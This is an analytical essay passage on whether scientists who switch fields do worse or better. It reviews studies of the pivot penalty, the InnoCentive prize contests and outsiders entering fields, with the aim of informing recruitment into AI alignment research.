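That is a large pivot, but not a very unusual one. In an earlier version of the study, *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), Hill, Yin and colleagues found that the median pivot score in 2020 was 0.82 for papers on COVID-19 and 0.60 for papers on other subjects. Among the COVID-19 papers, one by a researcher who had worked on a coronavirus in camels and on other viruses from bats scored 0.18, one by a researcher who had worked on HIV and influenza vaccines scored 0.51, and one by a researcher who had modelled urban crime scored 0.95. A neuroscientist's first paper on language models would probably score close to the crime modeller's.

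Because the measure looks back three years, our physicist's new papers count as small pivots once she has published only on machine learning for that long. If they are good, they raise the average for researchers who stay in their field. Hill and colleagues also compared each paper with all of its author's earlier work and found much the same penalty, but even then a mover's new papers gradually become part of the record her later ones are compared with.

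Two other choices in the main analysis matter for recruitment. It averages pivot size across a paper's authors, so one newcomer among four specialists barely changes the figure. It also includes only researchers with at least five papers, which leaves out beginners.

### How large the penalty is

Hill and colleagues call a paper a hit if it is among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. They sorted 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 into twenty equal groups by pivot size. Hits made up 7.4 percent of the group with the smallest pivots and 2.2 percent of the group with the largest. Other measures of success show the same pattern. The patent figures below come from the 2024 version, which used technology codes instead of journals to measure distance.

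| | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that are hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Average citations, relative to field and year | about 30% above | about 55% below |
| Average citation percentile | 58th | 36th |
| Preprints published within five years | nearly all | about two-thirds |
| Patents among the 5% most cited | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The preprint row covers about a million manuscripts that researchers posted online between 2015 and 2018. It suggests that the figures for published papers flatter the movers, because more of their work never reaches a journal. If a third of the most distant work goes unpublished, the true hit rate is nearer 1.5 percent than 2.2. (The supplement to the *Nature* paper describes this as a rate "two-thirds lower", but the multiplication gives a fall of one third.)

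Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with the same researcher's other papers, because scientists who make large jumps might be weaker scientists. A researcher's closest work was 2.1 percentage points more likely than the rest to be a hit, and the most distant work was 1.8 points less likely. This 3.9-point gap is three-quarters of the 5.2-point gap between the extreme groups in the whole sample, so differences between people explain some of the penalty but not most of it.

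Papers with small pivots were three to seven times as likely as papers with large ones to be among the most cited, at thresholds from the top 10 percent to the top 0.1 percent, and the most distant work was especially rare at the highest levels. These citation records don't support the argument, often made by supporters of outsiders, that big moves produce more failures but also more great successes. Irving's case for recruiting widely into alignment relies on something like this argument. The top 0.1 percent still contains tens of thousands of papers, so outsiders could have an advantage in the handful of discoveries that start a new field, but showing that would take other evidence.

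The penalty for changing subject appears in 93.5 percent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and it has grown over time in 88 percent of them. One likely reason for the growth is that newcomers to every field now have to learn more before they can contribute. When a scientist moves to a new broad field, such as from physics to biology, the chance of a hit paper falls by about 40 percent.

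Three of the exceptions are small areas of computer science, where papers further from their authors' earlier work did slightly better. The larger areas show the usual penalty, but the measure works poorly in computer science because researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and the databases treat each year's conference as a new journal. People can therefore appear to have moved when they haven't. Much machine-learning research appears at conferences too, so applying the exact figures to alignment is risky.

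The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, obtained one evaluation of the 2024 version. Kao and Reinstein (2025) summarise its concerns in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*: the neglected benefits of pivoting, the timing of rewards, changes in what journals prefer, and the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. Hill and colleagues answer two of these well. The penalty is similar whether they count citations over two, five or ten years, so it can't be explained by distant work taking a little longer to find readers. It also remains when they replace the journals with 154 fields, although only 5 percent of papers have a pivot size above 0.5 on that coarser scale.

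The complaint about neglected benefits is harder to answer. A physicist who moves into biology may make several biologists better at mathematics. The biologists' papers then do well, but the physicist's citation record doesn't reflect this help. A small field could gain a lot from such a person.

### Unfamiliar names or weaker work

The penalty could arise because readers overlook good work by people they don't know. The evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu argues in Undark's *The Many Perils of the ‘Pivot Penalty’* (2025) that this is part of the explanation, though he accepts that learning a new field is hard and ought to be. A programme whose staff read applicants' work themselves can ignore the penalty if it is mostly a matter of reputation, but not if the work is worse.

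To test how much of the penalty comes from reputation, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same person had published in the same journal, where the readers should be roughly the same. Across each author's papers in all journals, their regressions estimate that the hit rate falls by 4.1 percentage points as pivot size goes from 0 to 1. Within a single journal, it falls by 3.1 points, or 26 percent less. This suggests that reputation explains about a quarter of the penalty, though the real share could be higher or lower. Journal editors turn down weak papers, which would hide some of the difference in quality, and readers of a broad journal may still know the author for only one of her subjects.

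The penalty also appears among people who have little reason to care about a scientist's standing in her old field. In the 2024 version, patents cited papers with the largest pivots 43 percent less often than those with the smallest. Investors also valued patents with the largest pivots 29 percent lower, as measured by how the company's share price moved when the patent office granted them.

If reputation is the cause of the penalty for changing subject, young scientists should suffer less, because they have less reputation to lose. Across all authors in 2010, the penalty was slightly milder for people early in their careers. But when Hill and colleagues looked within individual careers and restricted the sample to authors who had each published five papers in the previous three years, the youngest did worst, which isn't what one would expect if young researchers were the most adaptable.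 From the smallest pivot to the largest, the hit rate fell by 5.0 points for authors in the first three years of their careers and by 3.1 points for those ten or more years in.

Working with others doesn't remove the penalty either. It appears in large and small teams, with and without new co-authors, and whether or not the paper acknowledges a grant, although larger teams and teams with new members had more impact overall. Joining experts in the new field may help more than merely adding co-authors. In *Paradise of Novelty—or Loss of Human Capital?* (2018), Sam Arts and Lee Fleming found that when inventors entered fields new to them, their patents became more novel but less valuable, and that the loss of value was smaller when they worked with someone who already knew the field. A fellowship with a good mentor provides roughly this kind of collaboration.

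Hill and colleagues also asked whether movers lack a grounding in the existing knowledge of their new field. They looked at which pairs of journals each paper cites, treating rare pairs as a sign of novelty and common pairs as a sign of convention. Earlier research had found that the most successful papers mix a lot of convention with a little novelty. Papers with large pivots had plenty of novelty but unusually little convention.

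The regressions don't support this explanation very well. Among papers of middling conventionality, the hit rate fell by 10.1 points from the smallest pivots to the largest, and adjusting for both novelty and conventionality reduced the drop only to 9.8 points. This result also weakens the objection that papers from larger pivots are cited less only because they are unconventional, at least where "unconventional" means citing an unusual mixture of journals. A good paper may still get fewer citations than it deserves if few people yet work on its question.

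The most plausible remaining explanation is that much of the distant work is weaker because its authors know less about the subject. That would fit Schraagen's experiment, in which psychologists from other areas designed taste tests that were logical but had practical flaws a specialist would have avoided. This explanation is inferred by elimination, though, because Hill and colleagues did not have specialists judge the papers.

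### Scientists whom events pushed or pulled

Scientists normally choose when to change direction, and may do so because their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore looked for scientists who had been pushed to move by an outside event. They started with 13,455 retracted papers, which journals had withdrawn as unreliable. About 165,000 other scientists had cited one of these papers before its retraction, and 18,505 of them had done so more than once. The comparison group had cited different papers from the same journal and year, and had published at a similar rate.

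After a retraction, scientists who had repeatedly relied on the paper moved slightly further from their earlier work than the comparison group did. Their average pivot size rose by 0.037 and their hit rate fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the change of direction caused the whole fall, a complete change of subject would lower the hit rate by 19 percentage points (0.7 divided by 0.037). Among all scientists who had cited a retracted paper at least once, the corresponding estimate is 16 points.

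These estimates are roughly four to five times as large as the penalty within ordinary careers. They shouldn't be taken literally, because few groups of scientists have a hit rate high enough to fall by 19 points. A similar test in psychology gives an even less plausible estimate. It covered 843 scientists who had repeatedly cited findings that a large replication project later failed to reproduce. Their pivot size rose by only 0.014 while their hit rate fell by 1.5 points, which implies that a complete change of subject would lower the hit rate by 112 points.

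Retractions probably do harm besides pushing people to move. A scientist loses a result that she had planned to build on, and readers may start to doubt everything in the area. Dividing the drop in performance by the change in pivot size wrongly attributes all of this harm to the move. The retractions do show that people whose line of research collapses move slightly and then do slightly worse. This is better evidence about a scientist who has to leave her field than about one who leaves a successful career because she finds alignment more important.

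COVID-19 drew scientists into a new subject. Few had specialised in coronaviruses before 2020, when demand for research on them surged. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that Hill and colleagues studied 83,000 papers on COVID-19 and 2.63 million others from that year. The papers had had little time to gather citations, so the researchers judged each one by how often its journal published highly cited work. By this measure, papers on COVID-19 appeared in better journals than average. But among these papers too, the further scientists had moved from their earlier work, the worse the journal, even when comparing papers by the same scientist.

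Strong demand for research on the pandemic didn't remove the penalty for changing subject. It did raise the average, so a scientist could gain by entering the subject even if people from closer fields gained more. Scientists chose whether to work on the pandemic, so it wasn't a natural experiment in the way the retractions were.

One result in the supplement is more favourable to outsiders. Among COVID-19 papers, impact fell with distance in only 59.5 percent of fields, compared with 89.5 percent for other papers in the same year. Some fields had as few as 20 papers on COVID-19, so many of these estimates are very noisy, and noise alone would pull the share towards 50 percent. But the lower share is also what we would expect if distance matters less when hardly anyone is an expert yet.

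### Studies that appear to disagree

Smaller studies of topic switching have reached conflicting conclusions. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (Zeng et al., 2018) followed physicists and computer scientists through their careers. One of the study's researchers told Chemistry World, in *How to change research area*, that it might be better to narrow one's focus early on, and that scientists who switch often later in their careers publish more papers but receive fewer citations for each. *Become a better you* (Yu, 2021) found almost the opposite among more than 14,000 physicists. Those who changed direction most were more likely to improve on their own earlier impact.

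*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (Yang, Ke and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. In its physics data, scientists who switched topics often had fewer citations, but successful scientists were also less likely to switch. Among scientists with similar records, the relationship between switching and citations almost disappeared. Past performance might also explain Yu's result. If scientists tend to move after a run of poor papers, their next papers will usually be better whether they move or not.

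They then separated how often scientists switched topics from how far they moved. After controlling for earlier success, they found that scientists who switched more often later received more citations, while those who moved further received fewer. The best-performing group, about 14 percent of the physicists, switched often to topics close to what they already knew. Their later papers received up to 19 percent more citations than those of scientists who switched rarely and moved far.

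That last group did worst of all, which is bad news for researchers from distant fields, because a scientist who leaves her field once and for good most resembles that group. The comparison also covers the rest of each career, which suggests the disadvantage can outlast the first few papers. But all of these moves were within physics, and the measure averages over many papers, so it can't isolate a person who makes one large move and then spends ten years in the new subject.

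Changing topic looks better in studies that measure originality. *What's the best way to change research fields*, a careers feature for scientists, describes a 2025 study of 1.4 million scientists in which those who changed topic introduced more novel ideas and drew on more diverse perspectives. Yang and colleagues also discuss a 2025 paper, by a different Yang, that measured changes of topic by how much the references in a scientist's new papers overlapped with those in earlier ones. Larger changes were associated with more novel, interdisciplinary and disruptive work, and possibly with somewhat fewer citations. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without also citing the work it built on.

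These findings are compatible with the pivot penalty. Hill and colleagues also found that distant work is more novel, and Arts and Fleming found both effects in the same inventors. The disagreement is over how much novelty is worth. A funder who wants a wider range of ideas may accept a lower success rate, but should then check that the new ideas are useful, because an unusual combination of references is easy to produce and may have no value.

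In a 2025 study of scientists' early careers, Pauline Mattsson and Sotaro Shibayama found that scientists who explored topics by trial and error while preparing to work on them developed creative skills that also helped with other topics. The effects lasted for more than ten years after a switch, according to a summary by the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives. This is some evidence that at least part of research taste is general. It might also help a selector choose between two physicists, because one who found her own problems may bring more transferable skill than one who worked on problems her supervisor chose.

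### A mover compared with a beginner

This evidence doesn't settle whether a programme should prefer an experienced physicist to a new graduate in machine learning. Hill and colleagues compare scientists who changed subject with those who stayed, or with their own earlier work. Beginners have no earlier papers, so Hill and colleagues can't calculate a pivot size for them.

A scientist can suffer the penalty for changing subject and still do much better than other people. Suppose 15 percent of a physicist's papers are hits, three times the normal rate of 5 percent. If the hit rate of her most distant papers is 1.8 percentage points lower, as it is for the average researcher, 13.2 percent of them are hits. The loss might instead be proportional. A drop of 1.8 points is 36 percent of the normal rate, and cutting her rate by 36 percent would leave it at 9.6 percent. Either way, her papers are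 still much more likely to be hits than a typical paper in the new field. A physicist whose success depended on one rare instrument could lose far more. But the usual penalty is too small to rule out an exceptional scientist, though it counts much more against an average one.

Beginners may also be a reasonable alternative to experienced outsiders. Kamal and Baten (2025) found, across 28 million articles, that teams with a higher share of first-time authors produced more disruptive work. They compared teams, so the effect might come from the kind of project that includes beginners rather than from the beginners themselves. Still, newcomers with no previous field may bring the freshness that people hope to get from outsiders. On the other hand, psychologists from other specialisms designed far better memory studies than undergraduates did in Schunn and Anderson's experiment, which favours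 experienced outsiders.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison at the start of a career. It covers 171,347 doctoral applications to a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5 percent of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject. These applicants had somewhat lower undergraduate grades. With grades and other credentials held equal, the average change of subject lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15 percent, which is about the same effect as a grade average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale.

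Once enrolled, the students who had changed subject took longer to finish. At any given time, their chance of graduating was 10.7 percent lower than that of otherwise similar students. But they published about as much, received about as many citations, and were no more or less likely to be among the top fifth of their year. So changing subject at this stage seems to delay students more than it lowers the quality of their work. It also doesn't make exceptional success more likely, which might have justified a special effort to recruit such people.

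The outsiders who were admitted did not outperform the other students, so there is no sign here that admissions committees undervalued outsiders. Prejudiced committees would have admitted only the very best outsiders, who should then have done better than the rest. This evidence is weak because it compares averages, and the right policy depends on the people near the cutoff. Most of these students also had little research experience, and a doctorate gives them years to catch up rather than the months they would have in a fellowship.

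A reference letter from someone in the new subject appeared to help. Greater distance clearly reduced an applicant's chances without such a letter, and the estimated reduction was 74 percent smaller with one, although on the main measure of distance this difference could be due to chance. Staff at alignment programmes find academic references hard to interpret, so a short project with an alignment researcher might serve the same purpose there. It would test whether the applicant can do the work and provide a referee whose standards the staff know.

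### The cost of redirecting scientists

Field-builders could also try to persuade established scientists who have no plans to change fields. Kyle Myers estimated what this costs in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes sets aside money for a particular topic. He examined how far scientists would depart from their usual work to apply for that money, and found that it took a substantial amount to get a scientist to make even a small change. Xiang and colleagues likewise say that scientists tend to avoid large pivots, even when big grants are available for a specific topic.

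The pivot penalty makes this reluctance look sensible. A professor who changes direction can expect less recognition for her next few papers, and her students and laboratory depend on her reputation. The grant has to compensate her for that as well as pay for the research. But Myers found that the scientists who competed for such grants were more productive, and that this might more than make up for the extra cost.

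Most applicants to a fellowship have already decided to move, so the programme mainly has to pay for their time while they learn. Dashun Wang, who led the study of the pivot penalty with Benjamin Jones, told Physics World that changing direction puts researchers at a disadvantage "at least initially". He advises institutions not to assume that a promising researcher will automatically thrive after a move, and to provide money, protected time or an established partner in the new field.

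A fund that wants professors to take up alignment will probably have to pay more, unless it can find problems close to their current work. When UK AISI writes problems in the language of complexity theory, a complexity theorist needs a much smaller pivot to start on them. A fund could also send problems to scientists who stay in their own fields, as companies did in the prize contests that Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani studied.

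## When outsiders solve problems that insiders could not

Companies sometimes publish a problem that their own scientists can't solve and offer a prize to anyone who can, a practice that researchers call broadcast search. In the best-known study of these contests, entrants were somewhat more likely to win if they thought the problem was further from their own field. Outsiders could be worth inviting even if they do worse on average, as the pivot penalty would suggest, because the company needs only one good answer and can throw the rest away.

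### Why distance might help

The idea is much older than the contests. In 1960, the sociologist Joseph Ben-David wrote in a study of medicine that "inventions are usually made by outsiders", who don't practise the occupation and so don't feel bound by its customs. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, cite findings from the 1970s that scientists from the margins tended to make the major innovations in molecular biology and in protein crystallography, which uses X-rays to work out the shapes of proteins.

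Outsiders may succeed because they don't know what a field considers impossible, or because they describe the problem differently. Jeppesen and Lakhani illustrate the second reason with an example from the social scientist Scott Page. On a grid with horizontal and vertical axes, a circle of radius 1 has the equation *x*² + *y*² = 1. If we describe each point by its angle and its distance *r* from the centre, the equation becomes *r* = 1. Rectangles, however, are easier to describe on the grid than with angles and distances. A problem that looks very hard to people trained in one system may therefore be easy for someone trained in another. Most new descriptions don't help, though, and Jeppesen and Lakhani expect any one outsider's chance of solving a given problem to be low.

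Lists of famous innovators can't show that outsiders do better, because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. If nine in ten discoveries in a field came from outsiders, but nine in ten of the people working in it were outsiders too, then outsiders and insiders did equally well. Outsiders are especially likely to make up most of a new field, where nobody has had time to train as an insider.

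Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh challenged the claim in 1983 with evidence from X-ray astronomy, which had grown up in the 1960s. Replies followed in 1984, and part of the dispute was over how to measure marginality. According to *The aging of a science and its exploitation of innovation*, most of the scientists who built up X-ray and radio astronomy had recently finished their doctorates, and older scientists were less likely to start work in either field. Whether these people were outsiders depends on the definition. *The genius of the amateur*, a popular case for outsiders in Works in Progress, includes people from other disciplines, people outside established institutions and people early in their careers. By that definition, a young astronomer could qualify through youth alone, despite having the same training as her seniors. Her success would support recruiting young people, but not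 people trained in other disciplines.

### The InnoCentive contests

Jeppesen and Lakhani studied InnoCentive, a website that grew out of the drug company Eli Lilly. Between 2001 and 2005, 26 companies used it to publish 166 scientific problems. The companies' own laboratories had already tried to solve most of them, in some cases for years. InnoCentive's staff helped each company write a statement of two or three pages, with criteria for success, a deadline and a prize that averaged about $30,000. Anyone with internet access could register, and more than 80,000 people eventually did. Entrants couldn't see each other's answers, and the companies judged the answers without knowing who had written them. For 58 percent of the problems, entrants had to show by experiment that their solution worked, while a written argument was enough for the rest.

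14,659 people opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted answers and 59 won prizes. The companies judged 49 of the problems, or 29.5 percent, to be solved. That rate is impressive for problems that professional laboratories had failed to solve, although we don't know how many the same laboratories would have solved with a few more months and the prize money.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the 993 entrants and got 320 usable replies, 39 of them from winners. Respondents rated the problem they had worked on from 1 (inside their field of expertise) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it). The average was 2.9, so most respondents were working inside their field or near its edge. After adjustment for hours of work, familiarity with similar problems and the kinds of people who chose to enter, each extra point of distance raised the chance of winning by about 3.3 percent.

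Jeppesen and Lakhani call this a change in the odds, but their standard error of 0.017 suggests that they mean percentage points. About 12 percent of the people in the survey had won. Three extra points of distance would raise a 12 percent chance to about 22 percent if the figure is in percentage points, but to about 13 percent if it is a change in the odds.

Either way, the evidence is weak. The 3.3 percent figure is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Before any adjustment, the correlation between distance and winning was 0.09, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample this size. When the researchers excluded 36 people who had worked in teams, the effect shrank slightly, and chance alone would produce an effect that large about one time in nine.

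Winners also knew they had won when they rated how far the problem was from their own field, and some may have overstated the distance to make their solution sound more impressive. They were twice as likely as other entrants to answer the survey, but the researchers checked and found no sign that this had distorted the result.

A bigger limitation is that these contests began where insiders had failed. A company's chemists had usually tried the obvious chemistry before the company published the problem, so a solution was more likely to come from another field. If chemists and physicists had started on the problem at the same time, the chemists might have done better. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that companies may have preferred answers that differed from their own failed attempts, and that people who felt very far from a problem probably never entered. They suspect that success would eventually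 fall as that distance grew, though they found no such decline among the people who did enter.

### What the winners brought

Popular accounts tend to leave out how well qualified these outsiders were. Of those who answered the survey, 65 percent had doctorates and another 19 percent had other advanced degrees. Among winners, 72.5 percent built at least partly on existing solutions, their own or someone else's, and losers did so about as often. Winners had worked two to three times as long on their entries as losers had. People who listed fewer scientific interests did slightly better, which suggests that specialists had a small advantage over generalists.

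One company had consulted leading toxicologists about a strange pathology in a drug study, and none could explain it. A protein crystallographer worked it out within weeks using methods common in her field. Another problem, about a delivery system made from food-grade polymer, had four winners: an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agricultural business, a specialist in drugs that pass through the skin, and an industrial scientist. Each used a different mechanism from their own line of work.

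John Harrison, whom Jeppesen and Lakhani use as their historical example, is a similar case. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, expected the solution to come from astronomy. Harrison, an outsider to astronomy but already a clockmaker, solved the problem with a very accurate clock.

None of these people had to change fields. The crystallographer spent a few weeks helping the toxicologists with a method from her own field. The contests therefore provide little evidence about how well a fellowship would work if it recruited her to become a toxicologist.

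In *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving*, Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues (2006) used the same contests to study which problems got solved. The best predictor was the range of scientific interests among the people who submitted answers. Widening that range by one standard deviation raised the chance of a solution by 39 percent. After controlling for this, they found that the number of answers made no clear difference. Problems were also more likely to be solved when each entrant had fewer interests, so the ideal set of entrants seems to have been a varied group of specialists. However, more entrants will usually have more interests between them, so it's hard to separate the effects of variety and numbers.

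Jeppesen and Lakhani also studied a second kind of marginality, exclusion from a profession's inner circle, by comparing women with men. In the survey, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. Among all 993 entrants the gap was smaller, with about 8 percent of women and 6 percent of men winning. The researchers suggest that exclusion may give people a fresh view of a problem. But they accept that the women who submitted answers may simply have been unusually able or had unusually good solutions, because women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit one. This finding is about who gets overlooked within a field, and it has little bearing on how far skill transfers between subjects.

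### Who moves in when a leading scientist dies

Contest entrants work on a question set by someone else. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines how outsiders affect a field when they choose their own questions. It looks at what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died while still doing research, comparing 3,076 subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

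After a star died, their collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison, while non-collaborators published 8.6 percent more. Within five years, the increase had made up for the decline. Non-collaborators published about 38 percent more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1 percent, but no more in the least-cited quarter.

Most of this growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield. They took on its central questions using newer ideas from elsewhere. This is good evidence that newcomers can improve a field. The deaths were often sudden, so it's unlikely that some other change in the subfield caused the growth.

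But most of these newcomers had moved only a short distance from their earlier work, much like the physicists who did best in the work of Yang and colleagues. Azoulay and colleagues defined a subfield as the articles most similar to a single paper by the star, and the typical subfield had only about 60 articles by the time the star died. Half of all pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no articles in common. One star, Ira Herskowitz, studied how yeast forms spores, and a biologist could count as an outsider to that subfield after years of working on another question about yeast. The researchers could also identify authors only if they worked at American medical schools or had grants from the US National Institutes of Health, so the outsiders in the study were mostly established biomedical scientists.

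The outsiders had stayed away until then, though few of the stars were in a position to block them. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on panels that review grant applications, and another three edited journals. The increase was larger when the star had been more eminent, and Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leader. If that's right, a field can lose good people who never apply, and studying its rejected applicants would not reveal the loss.

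The newcomers' total output did not rise, so their new papers replaced ones they would have written in other fields. A funder that cares most about one field may be happy with this exchange, but it shouldn't count all the new papers as a gain for science.

### Papers that travel to a distant audience

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, found that distance predicts success across millions of papers, which is harder to square with the pivot penalty. They built a model that predicts which keywords, and which cited journals, will appear together in the next year's papers. For two keywords, the number of papers that the model expects is

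*rs*(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …).

Here *r* and *s* measure how popular the two keywords are, *a*₁ is the probability that the first keyword belongs to topic 1, *b*₁ is the same for the second keyword, and so on for each topic. Suppose there are only two topics. If the first keyword has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second has 0.8 and 0.2, the sum in brackets is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. If the second keyword instead has 0.1 and 0.9, the sum is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the model predicts about a quarter as many papers that combine the two. A combination counts as surprising if the model gives it a low probability.

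In biomedicine, nearly half of the papers that were most surprising in both their keywords and their cited journals became hits (the top 10 percent by citations), about five times the normal rate. To see where surprising work comes from, Shi and Evans measured what they call expeditions, meaning how far a paper's journal is from the journals where its authors had published before. Papers from the longest expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. Authors with varied careers and teams with varied backgrounds also did better than average, but by less. The pattern for expeditions was even stronger in physics but was not statistically significant in patents.

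Hill and colleagues found the opposite at the same 10 percent threshold. Shi and Evans point out that their data include only published papers and leave out cross-field papers that journals rejected. But the pivot penalty appears among published papers too, so the missing papers can't explain the whole disagreement.

A more likely explanation is that the two teams measured different kinds of distance. Pivot size depends on which journals a paper cites, while expedition length depends on which journal publishes it. Suppose the crystallographer publishes her solution in a toxicology journal. If nearly all her references are to crystallography, her pivot is small but her expedition is long. If she instead retrains as a toxicologist and cites only toxicology, her expedition is still long, but her pivot is large too. So scientists may do well when they take tools they know to a new audience, and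 badly when they have to rely on knowledge new to them. Calculating both measures for the same papers could test this.

Journals' selection of papers could also explain some of the result. A toxicology journal has little reason to publish a crystallographer unless her paper is unusually good, so published expeditions may be better than average because editors held them to a stricter standard. Shi and Evans describe their result as a correlation and call for experiments to test whether expeditions cause the success.

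Findings on papers that combine disciplines are also mixed. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* reports the finding in its title, but also describes an earlier study of Dutch physicists in which interdisciplinary programmes had less impact than programmes at the core of physics. *Unlocking the Secrets of Interdisciplinary Research*, by Xu, Zheng and colleagues, describes an analysis of more than a million articles in which the benefits varied by discipline. An insider who reads widely can also write an interdisciplinary paper, so these studies don't show whom a programme should recruit.

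### One success among many attempts

The average quality of outsiders' work matters less when only the best attempt counts. InnoCentive's 166 problems drew roughly 1,640 answers, of which 75 (less than 5 percent) won prizes. The companies still got solutions to almost a third of their problems, and they paid only for those.

The entrants were not paid for failed attempts. If the hours reported in the survey are typical, the entrants together spent about 1,200 hours for each problem solved, or more than seven months of full-time work. A programme that pays its researchers would have to pay for all of that time.

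If *n* people each have an independent chance *p* of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 100 outsiders each have an independent 1 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 63 percent. For ten insiders with an independent 10 percent chance each, it is 65 percent. But insiders who went to the same graduate schools and read the same papers may all try the same approach. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or fail together, their chance is only 10 percent, the same as for one of them alone.

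A programme usually has to decide whom to add to its existing group. The table shows the chance of at least one success if one more person joins a group of ten insiders.

| | Insiders work independently | Insiders all succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Ten insiders | 65.1% | 10.0% |
| Ten insiders and another insider | 68.6% | 10.0% |
| Ten insiders and one outsider | 65.5% | 10.9% |

Although the outsider is only a tenth as likely to succeed as an insider, she is the better addition if the insiders are all alike. Real insiders are somewhere between these extremes. If we don't know which column describes a field, the outsider is the better choice on these numbers only if we are at least 78 percent confident that the insiders succeed or fail together. If her chance of success were 5 percent, the required confidence would fall to about 28 percent. The case for outsiders therefore depends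 on how alike the insiders are and how good the outsiders are, and neither is easy to measure.

The number of outsiders also matters. A contest can attract 100 outsiders for little more than the cost of one prize, but a fellowship with ten places can admit only ten. Ten independent outsiders with a 1 percent chance each would have a 9.6 percent chance of at least one success, which is slightly lower than the chance for ten identical insiders. The outsiders might also resemble each other. For example, ten physicists who all see the problem as a question about magnets are no more independent than ten insiders.

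Most research also differs from a contest because useful contributions add up. When team members rely on each other's experiments, the total depends on what everyone contributes, and a lower average does real damage.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

All of these figures assume that someone can recognise the right answer. Suppose 1 in 100 of the outsiders' answers is right, and the judges accept every right answer but also 5 percent of the wrong ones. For every 100 answers, they will accept the right one and about five wrong ones, so an accepted answer has only a 17 percent chance of being right. If 1 in 10 answers were right, as with the insiders above, about 69 percent of the answers the same judges accepted would be right. The two groups are almost equally likely to produce a solution, but the outsiders' solution is much harder to tell apart from the wrong answers.

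A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If it also lets through 5 percent of wrong answers, only about one wrong answer will pass both checks for every four right ones. An experiment is often such a check, since a compound either does what the company wants or it doesn't. A second expert with the same training is less useful, because the same wrong answers may fool both experts.

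Judges also reject right answers. *Dismantling Knowledge Boundaries at NASA* (Lifshitz-Assaf, 2018) notes that research professionals have a reputation for turning down good work from outside their discipline. If judges rejected half of the right answers in the example, they would accept about ten wrong answers for every right one. Hiding entrants' names protects against prejudice about who they are, but judges can still see that an answer uses unfamiliar methods.

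### When outsiders are worth inviting

Outsiders need a problem that they can understand without years in the field. InnoCentive's problems met this condition because a company's scientists had already separated one question from a larger project and worked with InnoCentive's staff to state what would count as an answer. Jeppesen and Lakhani regard this preparation as essential to using a contest. The contests therefore show that outsiders can answer questions that insiders have formulated, which is a narrower skill than research taste. When nobody can yet state the problem clearly, outsiders first have to learn enough to help formulate it, and they lose much of their advantage over other newcomers.

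Checking has to be reliable, and quick enough for the number of answers that arrive. An InnoCentive problem attracted ten answers on average, few enough for a company's scientists to read and test. If each answer takes a senior researcher a month to evaluate, 100 answers will take more than eight years of that person's time, and it may be better to rely on a few good insiders. A programme will also probably get nothing unless it can support many attempts or has reason to think that a particular outsider's chances are much better than 1 percent.

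An outsider's chances depend mostly on whether they have a relevant tool. In the contests, people judged this for themselves after reading the full problem statement. About 240 people opened a typical problem, and ten submitted an answer. Fellowship applicants often know only the general subject, so they can't make the same judgement. A programme could send them several specific open problems and ask which of their methods they would use, and why they expect those methods to work where the insiders' methods failed.

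## Earlier fields that recruited scientists from elsewhere

The scientists who won InnoCentive's prizes could return to their own fields afterward, but others have changed fields permanently, sometimes in large numbers and with foundation funding. The best-known example is molecular biology, which physicists and chemists helped to found between the 1930s and the 1950s. In one popular account, the forum post *A report on scientific branch creation*, a single foundation officer "basically created" the field by funding it early.

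Molecular biology is famous because it succeeded, so as evidence it has the same weakness as a list of famous innovators. Such cases can show how scientists managed a large change of subject, but not how often such attempts succeed. Evaluations of retraining programmes could help estimate the success rate, though few follow anyone besides the participants.

### Physicists and chemists in biology

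The foundation officer was Warren Weaver, a classical physicist who ran the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation from 1932. He wanted to bring the techniques of physics and chemistry into biology, and in 1938 he named the result "molecular biology". He favoured grants of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years, and often gave them to physical scientists and biologists working together (Kohler 1976, *The Management of Science*). For example, the physicist Niels Bohr, the chemist George von Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh shared a grant to use radioactive atoms in physiology.

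Physicists could offer biologists instruments that hardly anyone else knew how to use, such as the ultracentrifuge, which spins samples fast enough to separate large molecules. At first only a few laboratories had such instruments, so people had to travel to them, and most of the instruments needed physicists, chemists and biologists to work together (Rheinberger 2012, *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*). From the late 1950s they became standard laboratory equipment. Knowing how to run one was therefore a rare skill for about twenty years, and physicists who arrived later couldn't rely on it.

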